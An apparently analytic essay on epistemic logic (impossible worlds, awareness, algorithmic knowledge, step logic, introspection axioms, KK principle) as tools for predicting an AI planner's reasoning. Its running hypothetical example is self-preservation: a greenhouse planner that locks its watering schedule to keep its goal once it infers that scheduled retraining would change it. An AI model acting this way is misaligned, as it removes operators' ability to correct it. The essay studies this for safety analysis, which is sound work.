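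A faster computer lets a planner work out more of what follows from its beliefs, but not all of it. In the worst case, every known method for testing whether a formula is a truth of propositional logic takes time that grows exponentially with the formula's length. For the richer logic that includes "all" and "some", no method gives the right answer in every case.

Some logicians keep the standard model and read it as a theory of implicit belief, or of what follows from an agent's information. This works well for some purposes. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, note that designers of distributed computer systems usefully describe a component as "knowing" something that it never calculates. But an agent that has to act on its knowledge must be able to compute it. Duc similarly argues that we need to know what an agent actually knows to explain or predict what it does. Safety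 analysts are trying to do this, so a theory of implicit belief isn't enough for them.

### The Friday example with five steps

In the original Friday example, the greenhouse planner was one step away from concluding that it would drop its goal. Suppose instead that on Monday morning it has only this belief:

- p₀: "The calendar lists my series for service on Friday."

It also believes five conditionals, p₀ → p₁, p₁ → p₂ and so on up to p₄ → p₅, which link p₀ to the following statements:

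- p₁: "A technician will service me on Friday."
- p₂: "The technician will install a new version of my software."
- p₃: "The installation will start a round of training."
- p₄: "The training will reward saving water."
- p₅: "I will drop my present goal."

As before, Thursday is the planner's last chance to lock the watering schedule, and it will do so only if it explicitly believes p₅ by then. On the standard model, it believes p₅ on Monday, because p₅ is true in every world where p₀ and the conditionals are true. On each weaker model, it can fail to believe p₅, but for a different reason.

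### Impossible worlds

In the 1970s Hintikka proposed that an agent may consider some worlds possible even though they contain contradictions, because it lacks the resources to detect them. He called these "impossible possible worlds". Veikko Rantala proposed something similar, which he called "seemingly possible" worlds. A planner still believes φ if φ is true in every world it considers possible, but those worlds can now include impossible ones. In an ordinary world, the truth of "p and q" depends on the truth of p and of q, whereas for an impossible world the analyst lists the true statements, in any combination.

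The Friday example needs only one impossible world, W\*, whose list contains p₀, the five conditionals and "not p₅". The planner keeps its six starting beliefs because they are true in W\* and in the ordinary worlds. It doesn't believe p₅, which is missing from W\*, so on Thursday it waters as usual. It believes whichever of p₁ to p₄ the analyst puts on the list.

Halpern and Pucella think the impossible-worlds approach suits someone who doesn't know whether a large number is prime. It is natural to say that she considers two worlds possible, one where the number is prime and one where it isn't, although arithmetic rules one of them out. But they found that philosophers had argued at length about the metaphysical status of impossible worlds but said little about which ones to put in a model.

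Their own suggestion is to start with a rough description that includes too many worlds, then apply a simple test that removes the clearly impossible ones. If the agent cares whether each of k numbers is prime, the description gives 2ᵏ worlds, one for each combination of answers, and only one of them is possible. A simple test can show that 3 is prime but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. As the agent puts more effort into the test, fewer impossible worlds remain. If W\* lists none of p₁ to p₄, a test can remove it only by making at least five inferences, because the fifth reaches the contradiction.

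### Awareness

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) adds awareness to the ordinary possible-worlds model of belief. In the 1988 version, each world comes with a set of statements that the agent is aware of. The agent implicitly believes φ if φ is true in every world the agent considers possible, and explicitly believes φ if it is also aware of φ. Being aware of a statement means being able to consider it, whether or not one thinks it true. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives the example of someone who knows the colour of her phone but isn't thinking about it while she reads a cookbook.

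Economists usually treat awareness as having the right concepts. On this reading, the greenhouse planner misses p₅ if it has no concept of its own goal. But if it has all the concepts in p₀ to p₅, it believes p₅ on Monday, however long the chain is. Fagin and Halpern's definition also allows the analyst to leave p₅ out of the awareness set for any other reason, such as the planner's lack of time, but the analyst has to supply that reason.

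The filter gives a strange result when someone else mentions the conclusion. Suppose an operator asks on Tuesday, "Do you expect to drop your goal?" The question makes the planner aware of p₅. Since the planner already believed p₅ implicitly, it immediately believes it explicitly, without making any inference.

Kubono and Tojo found this flaw by imagining two students in a geometry exam. The question is whether a certain angle is 30 degrees, and the solution uses a theorem about the exterior angles of a triangle. Both students have learned the theorem, but only one thinks of it, and the other gets stuck. The answer follows from what the stuck student has learned, so she knows it implicitly, and the question has made her aware of it. Fagin and Halpern's definition therefore implies that she knows the answer explicitly, even though she couldn't find it.

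In Kubono and Tojo's own logic, an agent can't tell apart two worlds that differ only in matters it is unaware of, and this limits what it explicitly knows. The student who doesn't think of the theorem can't rule out worlds where the angle is some other size, so she doesn't explicitly know that it is 30 degrees. Kubono and Tojo prove that their logic can express everything Fagin and Halpern's can, and more. *On Translating Epistemic Operators in a Logic of Awareness* (Kubono, 2026) shows how to translate part of their logic into a type of model that economists use to represent awareness.

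In the greenhouse, the new logic would help if the planner had never thought about, say, p₃, and an operator then mentioned p₅. It doesn't help if the planner is aware of every link but hasn't had time to connect them. Kubono and Tojo deliberately set aside such cases, such as a chess player who knows the rules thoroughly but misses a checkmate because there are so many moves to search.

### Algorithmic knowledge

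Halpern, Moses and Vardi treat an agent's way of reasoning as part of its state, which consists of some data and an algorithm. Given the data and a statement φ, the algorithm outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent explicitly knows φ if the output is "Yes". A "No" means that the agent doesn't know φ, not that φ is false. A "?" means that the algorithm can't determine whether the agent knows φ.

Two blackjack players can look at the same cards and draw different conclusions because they use different algorithms. An expert who counts cards also has more data, because he remembers cards from earlier rounds. An analyst can likewise ask separately what data the greenhouse planner has stored and what conclusions it can draw from that data.

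An algorithm is sound if it outputs "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows the statement and "No" only when it doesn't. If the algorithm isn't sound, its "Yes" shows only that the agent believes the statement, perhaps falsely. Soundness alone is easy to satisfy, since an algorithm that always outputs "?" is sound. But a sound algorithm can also be used to define awareness, which Fagin and Halpern's definition left open. If we say that an agent is aware of φ whenever its algorithm outputs "Yes" or "No" for φ, then algorithmic knowledge is exactly implicit knowledge plus awareness.

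Suppose the planner's algorithm can follow a chain of at most three conditionals. Given p₅, it outputs "?", and the planner waters as usual on Thursday. An algorithm that can follow five conditionals outputs "Yes" on Monday. The days make no difference, because Halpern and colleagues assume that an algorithm finishes within one round of the model, however much computation it needs. They would represent a longer calculation by splitting it over several rounds.

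This kind of knowledge may also fail to affect what the planner does. The planner counts as knowing p₅ if its algorithm would output "Yes" when given p₅, even if nothing ever prompts the planner to run it. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar case in computer networks, where machine A keeps sending a message to machine B until B acknowledges it. A may already have enough information to infer that the message arrived, perhaps because a third machine has sent A something that it could only have sent after B got the message. But A's designers usually have it check only for the acknowledgement, so A keeps sending. To predict what the greenhouse planner will do, an analyst would have to know which questions it runs its algorithm on, as well as which ones it could answer.

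### One step at a time

Around 1990, Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed step-logic, later known as active logic, in which reasoning takes time. The agent has a stock of sentences and at each time step adds the new sentences it has inferred. It believes φ at a given time if φ is already in the stock. Halpern and colleagues treat this as a special case of algorithmic knowledge in which the algorithm only checks whether φ is in the stock.

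If the greenhouse planner makes one inference a day, it reaches p₁ on Monday, p₂ on Tuesday, p₃ on Wednesday and p₄ on Thursday. On Thursday it therefore expects training that rewards saving water, but hasn't yet worked out what the training will do to its goal. It reaches p₅ on Friday, too late to lock the schedule. At two inferences a day it would reach p₅ on Wednesday, with a day to spare.

How long a planner needs also depends on what counts as a step. Some planners might make several inferences at once and join conditionals together. Such a planner could infer p₁ on Monday and also work out that p₁ leads to p₃ and that p₃ leads to p₅. It could then infer p₃ on Tuesday and p₅ on Wednesday, taking three days for a chain of five links, and it would save more time on a longer chain. So an analyst who counts the links in an argument and assumes that the planner will go through them in order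 could overestimate how long it needs.

Duc builds the act of inference into the axioms. Where axiom K gives the agent the conclusion automatically, Duc's version says only that the agent can come to know it by applying *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B":

K(A) and K(A → B) → ⟨MP⟩ K(B)

Here ⟨MP⟩ means "possibly after applying *modus ponens*". The axiom implies that the greenhouse planner can reach p₅ by applying the rule five times. It doesn't establish that the planner will do so, or how long it would take.

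*The Effort of Reasoning* (Solaki 2022) adds limits on resources such as time and memory. Each inference uses some of these resources and reduces the agent's remaining capacity, by an amount that can depend on the rule applied. Experiments suggest that people find *modus tollens*, which leads from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A", harder than *modus ponens*. Suppose the planner's last conditional were "If I keep my present goal, the training will not reward saving water." This is logically equivalent to p₄ → p₅, but the planner would need *modus tollens* to get from it to p₅, and might not have enough capacity left. A planner that makes one inference a day reaches p₅ late, whereas one that runs out of capacity after four inferences will not reach it unless its capacity recovers.

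This model also explains how an agent rules out impossible worlds. When the agent applies a rule, it adds the conclusion to each impossible world that contains the premises. If the conclusion contradicts something already in that world, the agent rules the world out instead. The first four inferences add p₁ to p₄ to W\*. The fifth would add p₅, but W\* contains "not p₅", so the planner stops considering W\* possible.

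### Whether the choice of model matters

| Model | The planner explicitly believes φ if | What the analyst must supply | Does it lock the schedule by Thursday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible worlds | φ is true in every world it considers possible, even impossible ones | The impossible worlds | Not while W\* is among them |
| Awareness | φ is true in every world it considers possible, and it is aware of φ | The awareness set | Only if it is aware of p₅ |
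| Algorithmic knowledge | Its algorithm outputs "Yes" for φ | The algorithm | Only if the algorithm can follow five conditionals and the planner runs it on p₅ |
| Step-by-step deduction | It has already inferred φ | The rules, and their speed or cost | Not at one inference a day, but yes at two |

Halpern and Pucella compared impossible worlds, awareness and algorithmic knowledge with a fourth approach, the syntactic one, which just lists the agent's beliefs. They start from other logicians' proof that, for any finite list of statements, each of the four approaches has a model in which the agent believes exactly those statements. In that sense the approaches are equally expressive. All four can therefore describe a planner that has its six starting beliefs but lacks p₅.

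In the proof for awareness, however, the agent considers no worlds possible, so it implicitly believes every statement, and the awareness set alone determines what it believes explicitly. Halpern and Pucella show that the equivalence fails if the agent must consider at least one world possible. An awareness model then can't describe a planner that explicitly believes both p₂ and "not p₂", because no possible world makes both true. Impossible worlds can still describe it, provided the model allows every world the planner considers possible to be an impossible one.

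The difference grows when beliefs come in degrees. Suppose the planner is certain of p₀ and of all five conditionals. In an awareness model the probabilities attach to ordinary possible worlds, so p₅ must also have probability 1, whatever the planner is aware of. With impossible worlds, the planner can give W\* a probability of 0.7 and p₅ a probability of only 0.3. This seems a more natural description of a planner that is halfway through its reasoning. It also affects the prediction, since a planner that gives p₅ a 30% chance may still lock the schedule if doing so is cheap. (Logical induction, which comes up again in connection with self-trust, is a method for improving such probabilities over time.)

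Halpern and Pucella think the choice between two approaches matters in practice even when both can describe the same beliefs, because each requires the analyst to justify different things. They recommend choosing according to why the agent doesn't know everything that follows from its beliefs. Awareness suits an agent that lacks a concept. Algorithmic knowledge suits one that lacks computing power, provided we know roughly how it computes. Impossible worlds suit an agent that is mistaken about what is possible.

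Knowing that the obstacle is computational may not be enough to choose a model. In one of their examples, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice doesn't know what algorithm Eve uses, but she can still use an awareness model in which Eve is aware of the message in some worlds and not in others, and assign a probability to each group of worlds. Analysts of advanced AI are often in Alice's position. They could estimate the chance that a planner has reached p₅ by Thursday without knowing how it reasons. But if the next version of the planner were twice as fast, a step-by-step model would help them update the estimate, while an awareness model wouldn't.

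### The opposite danger

The result about equal expressiveness also has a drawback. A model that can describe an agent with any list of beliefs rules nothing out. Halpern and Pucella show that without further restrictions these approaches have no laws of belief, so an agent can believe "p and q" without believing p. The greenhouse planner might believe p₅ and none of the reasons for it, or hold all its starting beliefs and never infer even p₁. An analyst could make such a model fit whatever the planner did on Thursday, but only after seeing what it did.

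Duc calls this second danger logical ignorance, and doubts that the obvious remedy, a limited form of closure, can work. Under limited closure, the agent draws all the easy consequences of its beliefs but not necessarily the hard ones. No real agent always reasons by one fixed set of rules, so even a weak closure rule will be wrong about some agents some of the time, and we would learn almost nothing from a rule weak enough to avoid this. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, describes the problem as a double challenge, because the agent in the model must be neither omniscient nor incompetent, and traces many failures to not separating knowledge from reasoning.

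One way to avoid this problem is to use the step-by-step models, which specify what the agent can infer next but leave open how much it has inferred so far. Solaki adds a requirement of minimal consistency, which draws on the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's idea of minimal rationality. An agent may consider a world possible that contains a hidden contradiction, but never one that contains both a statement and its negation. So the greenhouse planner can consider W\* possible for a while, but not a world that contains both p₅ and "not p₅".

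Another approach restricts where beliefs come from. Song (2022) starts with a belief base, a set of statements that the agent actually has, and computes from it what the agent is aware of, so the analyst can't choose the awareness set freely. Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini let an agent form explicit beliefs only through perception or inference. With either restriction, an analyst who claims that the planner believes p₅ has to explain how it came to believe it.

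Fagin and Halpern suggested a third possibility, called local reasoning. They picture the agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs. The agent can reason perfectly within a cluster but may fail to combine beliefs from different clusters, and the clusters may even contradict each other. This fits the original Friday example well, since the planner may have got its two beliefs from different documents. If they are in different clusters, the planner can miss a conclusion that is only one step away, however fast it reasons within each. A question that involves both clusters could lead the planner to draw that conclusion at once.

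Recent logics limit other things, and several would leave the five-step planner omniscient about p₅. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) caps how deeply an agent can nest beliefs about beliefs, as in "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows". *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) presents a planning algorithm with such a cap. The algorithm finds a plan whenever one exists within the cap, and it can eventually solve any solvable problem by raising the cap step by step. But the Friday chain contains no beliefs about beliefs, so the cap wouldn't delay the planner.

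Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, take into account a statement's topic. They adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England could consider whether England could avoid a war with France, but not whether it could avoid a nuclear war, since he had no concept of one. Adding "and England either can or can't avoid a nuclear war with France" to "England can avoid a war with France" gives a logically equivalent statement, but William could consider only the shorter one. In their logic, an agent is ignorant of whether φ is true if it doesn't grasp the topic of φ or considers both answers possible. By this definition, a planner that grasped the topic of p₅ and was certain of its starting beliefs wouldn't be ignorant of p₅, no matter how many steps away it was.

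*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) deals with the resources an agent needs to get information. Its logics have a separate knowledge operator for each budget, so they can distinguish what an agent could observe in principle from what it can observe within its budget. These logics would suit a planner that doesn't yet have the calendar and has to spend time or energy looking it up. The greenhouse planner already has its evidence, and its problem is that reasoning from that evidence takes resources.

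Some recent safety work keeps the standard model of knowledge. In *Logic of Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, Tao and Zhang (2025) use S5 for knowledge in a logic for autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. They add an operator for cognitive ability, which covers foreseeing an outcome or explaining it afterwards. Under one of their principles, a car that knows ψ leads to φ and can explain ψ can also explain φ. They offer this partly as a standard for designers to aim for, which makes more sense as a use of closure than prediction does.

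One accident they discuss is the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The Uber test car detected her six seconds before the crash but classified her as an unknown object, and it didn't determine that it had to brake until 1.3 seconds before the impact. The car's main error was in recognition, not deduction, but like the greenhouse planner it reached the right conclusion too late to act on it. S5 by itself can't represent that delay, because it includes no time between having information and knowing what follows from it.

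## Knowing what one believes and what one does not

Besides closure, S5 and KD45 both assume positive introspection (axiom 4), which concerns the beliefs a planner has, and negative introspection (axiom 5), which concerns the beliefs it lacks. Ding, Holliday and Zhang (2019), in *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?*, observe that computer scientists and game theorists largely take the two axioms for granted, although they were highly controversial in early philosophical work on epistemic logic. The objections to the two axioms are quite different, and some apply to knowledge but not to belief.

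### A small countermodel to each axiom

Axiom 4 requires the arrows of a Kripke model to be transitive (two arrows in a row imply a direct one), and axiom 5 requires them to be Euclidean (worlds reached from the same world have arrows to each other).

The earlier example with worlds A, B and C breaks axiom 4, because arrows lead from A to B and from B to C but none leads from A to C. Any missing arrow of this kind breaks the axiom. Let p be a statement that is true in exactly the worlds that A has arrows to. The planner in A knows p, but it can't rule out B, where it wouldn't know p, so it doesn't know that it knows p.

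Axiom 5 fails in a model with only two worlds. In the world Fresh, the greenhouse calendar is up to date and the planner will be retrained on Friday. In the world Stale, the operators have cancelled the retraining but forgotten to change the calendar. A planner with a reliable calendar knows what it reads there, so the only arrow from Fresh leads back to Fresh. In Stale, the planner can't tell that anything is wrong, so arrows lead to both worlds. The planner in Stale doesn't know that it will be retrained, because it won't be. But for all it knows, it is in Fresh, where it does know this, so it doesn't know that it lacks this knowledge.

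The arrows in the calendar model are transitive, so axiom 4 can hold where axiom 5 fails. For knowledge, axiom 5 cannot hold where axiom 4 fails, because axioms T and 5 together imply axiom 4. Any successful argument against axiom 4 for knowledge therefore also counts against axiom 5.

### The margin-for-error argument

Philosophers call axiom 4 for knowledge the KK principle. The best-known argument against it comes from Timothy Williamson's book *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000). Suppose the greenhouse planner watches the gauge on its water tank through a camera. The gauge reads 60, and the planner can tell two readings apart only if they differ by more than 1. The argument has five premises:

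1. The planner knows that the reading is not 0.
2. For every number i, the planner knows the following about itself: if it knows that the reading is not i, then the reading is not i + 1.
3. The planner knows whatever follows from what it knows (closure).
4. If the planner knows something, it knows that it knows it (axiom 4).
5. Whatever the planner knows is true (axiom T).

Premise 2 states the margin for error. If the reading were 31, the planner couldn't tell it from 30, so it wouldn't know that the reading was not 30. Therefore, if it does know that the reading is not 30, the reading is not 31. A planner that understands the limits of its camera can work this out for every number.

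By axiom 4, the planner knows that it knows the reading is not 0. Premise 2 and closure then imply that it knows the reading is not 1. By axiom 4 again, it knows that it knows this, so it also knows that the reading is not 2. After sixty rounds it knows that the reading is not 60. But the reading is 60, and nobody can know something false.

At least one premise must be false, and Williamson rejects axiom 4 rather than closure. A real planner could violate closure by running out of time long before the sixtieth round, but Williamson answers that the argument can be about an ideal reasoner. If even an ideal reasoner violates the KK principle, we can hardly expect worse reasoners to satisfy it.

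The other premises are consistent without axiom 4. When the reading is 60, the planner considers 59, 60 and 61 possible. It knows that it knows something only if that thing is true at every reading from 58 to 62, and each further level of knowledge widens this range by one on each side. So the planner can know that the reading is not 0, know that it knows this, and so on for 59 levels. The sixtieth level fails because its range includes 0.

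Few planners will need sixty levels, but when the knowledge is more precise, the failure comes at the first extra level. Suppose the operators want the pump to run only when the reading is at most 61. A planner that runs the pump whenever it knows this condition holds will run it at every reading up to 60. If a cautious designer tells the planner to run the pump only when it *knows that it knows* this, the pump will run only up to 59. An analyst who assumed axiom 4 would predict that the extra check makes no difference.

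Williamson's *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* responds to the objection, which a defender of KK might raise, that the result depends on an unrealistically simple model. It uses an unmarked clock with one hand and allows the observer to have quirks, such as better eyesight around some positions than others or uncertainty about how well they see. The main requirement is that the model as a whole doesn't favour any position of the hand. If the observer can rule out some position but can't detect some very small rotation, the arrows can't be transitive. A chain of undetectable rotations leads from the true position to the one the observer has ruled out, so transitivity would make that position possible after all.

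### Which premise the defenders reject

The KK principle has considerable intuitive support. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, point out that it sounds incoherent to say that it is raining while refusing to take a stance on whether one knows that it is. If KK were false, a coherent speaker could sometimes be justified in saying this. Because nobody automatically forms all the extra beliefs, they defend a modest version, on which someone who knows something is *in a position* to know that they know it.

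Most defenders of KK keep closure and reject or restrict premise 2. Robert Stalnaker, in *Luminosity and the KK thesis* (2015), and Daniel Greco, in *Could KK be OK?* (2014), explain knowledge in terms of the information that an agent's state carries when conditions are normal. Suppose the camera image puts the planner in a state that normally occurs only when the reading is between 58 and 62. Then in normal conditions the planner knows that the reading is in that range. The planner knows this in every normal case of that state, so it also knows that it knows. Premise 2 fails at the edge of the range. If the reading is 58, the planner knows that the reading is not 57, even though 57 is only one step away.

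Williamson objects that what is normal can itself change. When women had only recently gained the vote, it was normal for women to vote, but it was not yet normal for this to be normal. So we can't infer "normally, normally p" from "normally p", and the argument for KK needs a step of that kind. He also thinks the account assumes too much self-knowledge at the start. A person's body carries exact information about their blood pressure, but they still have to measure it. A planner's memory likewise contains an exact record of its state, and the planner may be no better at reading that record than at reading the gauge.

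Das and Salow start from how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday may wonder whether to take an address book, recall where each friend lives, and conclude that they know all the addresses. They thought about their friends' addresses and hardly at all about themselves. The philosopher Alex Byrne describes this as following a rule: "If p, believe that you know that p." An agent follows the rule only if it starts from something it knows, so the resulting belief must be true.

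The difficulty is that an agent can apply the same rule to a belief that falls short of knowledge. In Das and Salow's version of Williamson's example, Mr Magoo judges the heights of trees and could easily make the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. Looking at a 100-inch tree, he knows that it is at least 95 inches tall. He could easily have formed the same belief about a 98-inch tree, when he would have known only that it was at least 93 inches tall. His belief that he *knows* the tree is at least 95 inches tall could therefore easily have been false, so it seems not to be knowledge.

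Das and Salow deny that the belief is unsafe in this way. Only beliefs formed on the same basis are relevant, and they argue that the basis is following the rule from something one knows, which Magoo wouldn't have been doing with the shorter tree. They support this with an example of ordinary deduction. Someone who sees a sheep in a field can infer, and so know, that there is a sheep or a cow in the field. This is true even if the sheep nearly escaped and, had it done so, somebody would have falsely told the observer it was there, leading to the same inference. If a deduction from something merely believed counted as having the same basis, this knowledge would be unsafe too, and closure would fail along with KK. Williamson replies that the natural test is whether the bases are similar. Similarity isn't transitive, and in his view Das and Salow introduce transitivity by requiring the bases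 to be identical instead.

Das and Salow say that their response blocks the original argument in the same way as that of Dokic and Égré (2009), who hold in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge* that reflective knowledge of what one knows needs no margin for error. The philosopher Michael Cohen (not the Cohen of the argument about reward) offers a related diagnosis in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* (2023). He argues that a margin principle describes what an agent learns from one inexact observation, but Williamson applies it to everything the agent knows. *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* likewise separates the situation before an observation, the observation and its result, and concludes that the argument against KK then loses its force.

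In the gauge example, these replies would limit premise 2 to what the planner can see. The planner can see that the reading is not 58. If it knows that it can see this, it can infer that the reading is not 59. But it has inferred this rather than seen it, so premise 2 no longer applies and the chain stops before 60.

Under this restriction, however, the planner can also see that the reading is not 62 and infer that it is not 61. It would then know that the reading is exactly 60, even though it can't tell 60 from 61 by looking. To do this, it would have to know exactly what it can and can't see, which is a lot to assume of a planner whose view of the gauge is blurred. I expect its view of its own perceptions to be somewhat blurred too.

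### Why the argument matters less for belief

Planners act on what they believe, whether or not it amounts to knowledge. The margin-for-error argument is weaker against axiom 4 for belief than for knowledge. Premise 2 would become "the planner believes that, if it believes the reading is not i, then the reading is not i + 1". Such a planner believes that its beliefs about the gauge have a margin for error. If it also satisfied closure and axiom 4, it would keep ruling out readings past 60 to the top of the gauge and end up believing that the gauge showed no reading at all. But it can avoid this by accepting that its beliefs about the gauge are sometimes wrong.

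A planner also has a simple way to satisfy axiom 4 for belief. Byrne's corresponding rule is "If p, believe that you believe that p." Unlike the rule for knowledge, it gives a true result even when p is false, because anyone who applies it does believe p. A planner that can reason from its belief that the tank is full could apply the rule and conclude that it believes the tank is full. It can repeat this as often as needed, although no finite planner could store the endless series of beliefs that axiom 4 implies.

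Das and Salow describe three kinds of exception, which affect closure in much the same way:

- The agent may lack a concept, such as the concept of itself or of knowledge.
- It may be unable to use what it knows in reasoning, like someone who knows a phone number only in the sense that their fingers can dial it.
- Thinking about the question may weaken the original belief. Someone who remembers that Germany won the 2014 World Cup may start to doubt it when asked whether they really know.

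The second exception seems especially relevant to AI systems. A planner might use a fact reliably in one routine, such as setting the pump, but be unable to use it when reasoning about itself. Axiom 4 can also cause trouble for a planner that reasons about its own proofs, a problem related to self-trust.

### Confident mistakes

The calendar model shows that a false belief can break axiom 5 for knowledge. A short argument shows that the problem is more general. Suppose the planner falsely believes that it will be retrained on Friday, and is confident enough to believe that it *knows* this.

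1. Since there will be no retraining, the planner doesn't know that it will be retrained.
2. By axiom 5, it knows that it doesn't know this.
3. Whatever it knows it also believes, so it believes that it doesn't know this.
4. But it also believes that it does know it, so its beliefs contradict each other.

A planner with consistent beliefs that satisfied axiom 5 for knowledge could therefore never be confidently wrong. Most analysts would not accept so strong an assumption if someone stated it openly. The assumption also matters for oversight, because if operators ask a planner to list everything it doesn't know, even an honest planner will leave out its confident mistakes.

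This objection doesn't affect axiom 5 for belief, because the axiom only concerns beliefs that the planner lacks, and in Stale the planner does believe that it will be retrained. KD45 can therefore describe a planner that is wrong about Friday, but S5 can't describe one that wrongly thinks it knows about Friday.

### Possibilities the planner has never considered

The second objection to axiom 5 applies to belief as well as knowledge. Suppose it has never occurred to the greenhouse planner that the operators might sell the greenhouse. It doesn't believe that they will sell it, and it has no belief about this lack of belief either. To believe "I have no view on whether they will sell the greenhouse", it would have to think of the sale. The usual references for this objection are the economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini, and later Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Rustichini.

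Standard models cannot represent a planner that thinks of a proposition for the first time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they begin with a fixed list of basic statements and assume that the list covers every proposition the agent could consider.

Dropping axiom 5 doesn't solve the problem. Three conditions on being unaware of a statement p seem reasonable:

1. A planner that is unaware of p doesn't know p, and doesn't know that it doesn't know p.
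2. A planner never knows that it is unaware of p in particular, since it would have to think of p to know this.
3. A planner that is unaware of p is also unaware of being unaware of p.

If u is the statement "the planner is unaware of p" and u is true, then by condition 3 the planner is unaware of u. By condition 1, it then doesn't know that it doesn't know u. But condition 2 says that no planner ever knows u, so "the planner doesn't know u" is true in every world of the model. In a standard model, a planner knows whatever is true in every world, so it knows that it doesn't know u, which contradicts the result from condition 1. The argument doesn't use axiom 5, so an analyst who wants to describe unawareness has to change the model itself, for example by adding the awareness operator.

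Another option is the logic of topics that Kubyshkina and Petrolo use, in which "the planner is ignorant of whether p" has the same topic as p. A planner that doesn't grasp the topic of p therefore doesn't grasp its own ignorance of p, so it counts as ignorant of that ignorance too. They add that William III could have worked out that England either can or can't avoid a nuclear war if someone had put the statement to him, but he was in no position to begin the inquiry himself.

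A planner that knows it has no answer to a question has a reason to investigate, but one that has never thought of the question does not, and making it reason faster wouldn't help.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* works through a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor foresees her plan and chooses its best response, so it will swerve if she commits to always daring. A "crazy" predictor always dares. If the predictor is crazy with probability c, always daring gives Alice −10c on average, while planning to swerve whenever the predictor dares gives her −1. The second plan is therefore better for her if c is more than 1/10.

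An Alice who has never thought of the crazy type expects 0 from always daring and sees no risk to insure against. An analyst who assumed axiom 5 would expect her to notice that she doesn't know which type she faces, and to take this into account. The example assumes that she thinks of the crazy type only when she sees the predictor dare. If she then reconsiders and swerves, an ordinary predictor can exploit this by daring so that she thinks of the crazy type. If she refuses to reconsider, she crashes into the crazy type. The Center on Long-Term Risk is concerned that early advanced AI systems might be under pressure to make binding commitments before they have thought of everything relevant.

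A planner can still suspect that it has missed something. Williamson notes that one can learn from reliable testimony that one violates negative introspection, as long as the witness doesn't say where. A planner with this general suspicion might keep some water in reserve or avoid irreversible commitments, but it couldn't prepare specifically for the sale of the greenhouse.

### When the axioms make no difference

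In many safety arguments, the human operators and the planner form beliefs about each other's beliefs. Ding and colleagues proved that, for a large class of these arguments, an analyst doesn't have to decide whether axioms 4 and 5 are true.

Write P for "the planner believes that", O for "the operators believe that" (treating the operators as one agent), and r for "the retraining will happen". Ding and colleagues call a formula agent-alternating if one agent's belief never appears inside another belief of the same agent without a different agent's belief in between. For example:

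| Formula | In words | Alternating? |
|---|---|---|
| P r | The planner believes r | Yes |
| P O r | The planner believes that the operators believe r | Yes |
| P O P r | The planner believes that the operators believe that it believes r | Yes |
| P P r | The planner believes that it believes r | No |
| P (O P r and P r) | The planner believes both that the operators believe that it believes r, and that it believes r | No |

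The theorem applies to logics of belief with at least two agents that have closure but no introspection axioms, with or without axiom D. Adding axiom 4, axiom 5 or both to such a logic doesn't make any new alternating formula provable. The result also covers arguments with finitely many premises, provided that all the premises and the conclusion are alternating, because such an argument can be written as a single "if … then" formula.

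To check an alternating formula, one follows arrows from world to world, never taking two of the planner's arrows or two of the operators' arrows in a row. In their proof, Ding and colleagues unfold a model into a tree of these alternating paths. An arrow that would repeat the agent of the previous step can't affect any alternating formula, so they can add such arrows to make each agent's arrows transitive and Euclidean. Any alternating formula that can be false without the introspection axioms can therefore also be false with them.

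The muddy children puzzle illustrates the theorem. Two of three children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. A parent announces that at least one child is muddy and asks any child who knows she is muddy to step forward, but nobody does. The first muddy child reasons that if she were clean, the second would have seen two clean foreheads and stepped forward, so she must be muddy. She has to reason about the second child's beliefs but not about her own. Ding and colleagues write out the whole derivation without using axiom 4 or 5.

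The result doesn't carry over to knowledge. If the operators know that the planner knows q, then the planner does know q, because only truths can be known. So if the planner knows that the operators know that it knows q, then it also knows that it knows q, and the operators' knowledge drops out of the formula. For example, the alternating statement "If the planner knows q, it knows that the operators can't rule out that it knows q" follows from axioms T and 4, but not from T alone.

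The statement can fail in the gauge example. When the reading is 60, the planner knows that it is at most 61, but for all the planner knows, it is exactly 61. If it were 61, operators who saw the gauge clearly and understood the camera's limits would know that the planner doesn't know the reading is at most 61. So the planner can't be sure that the operators would leave open the possibility that it does know this.

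Axiom 5 also adds conclusions about knowledge. In S5, if the planner can't rule out that the operators know that it knows r, then r is true. The calendar model is a counterexample. In Stale, no retraining will take place, but the planner can't rule out being in Fresh, where the operators know that it knows about the retraining. An analyst who used S5 would conclude that the retraining was going to happen.

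For knowledge, the class of formulas for which the axioms make no difference is much smaller. It contains only the nonrepeating formulas, in which no agent's knowledge appears anywhere inside knowledge of the same agent. With two agents, the deepest nesting this allows is one agent knowing what the other knows, as in "the planner knows that the operators know r". The theorem about belief also fails in general once an analyst adds common belief, in which everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Common belief already includes beliefs about one's own beliefs.

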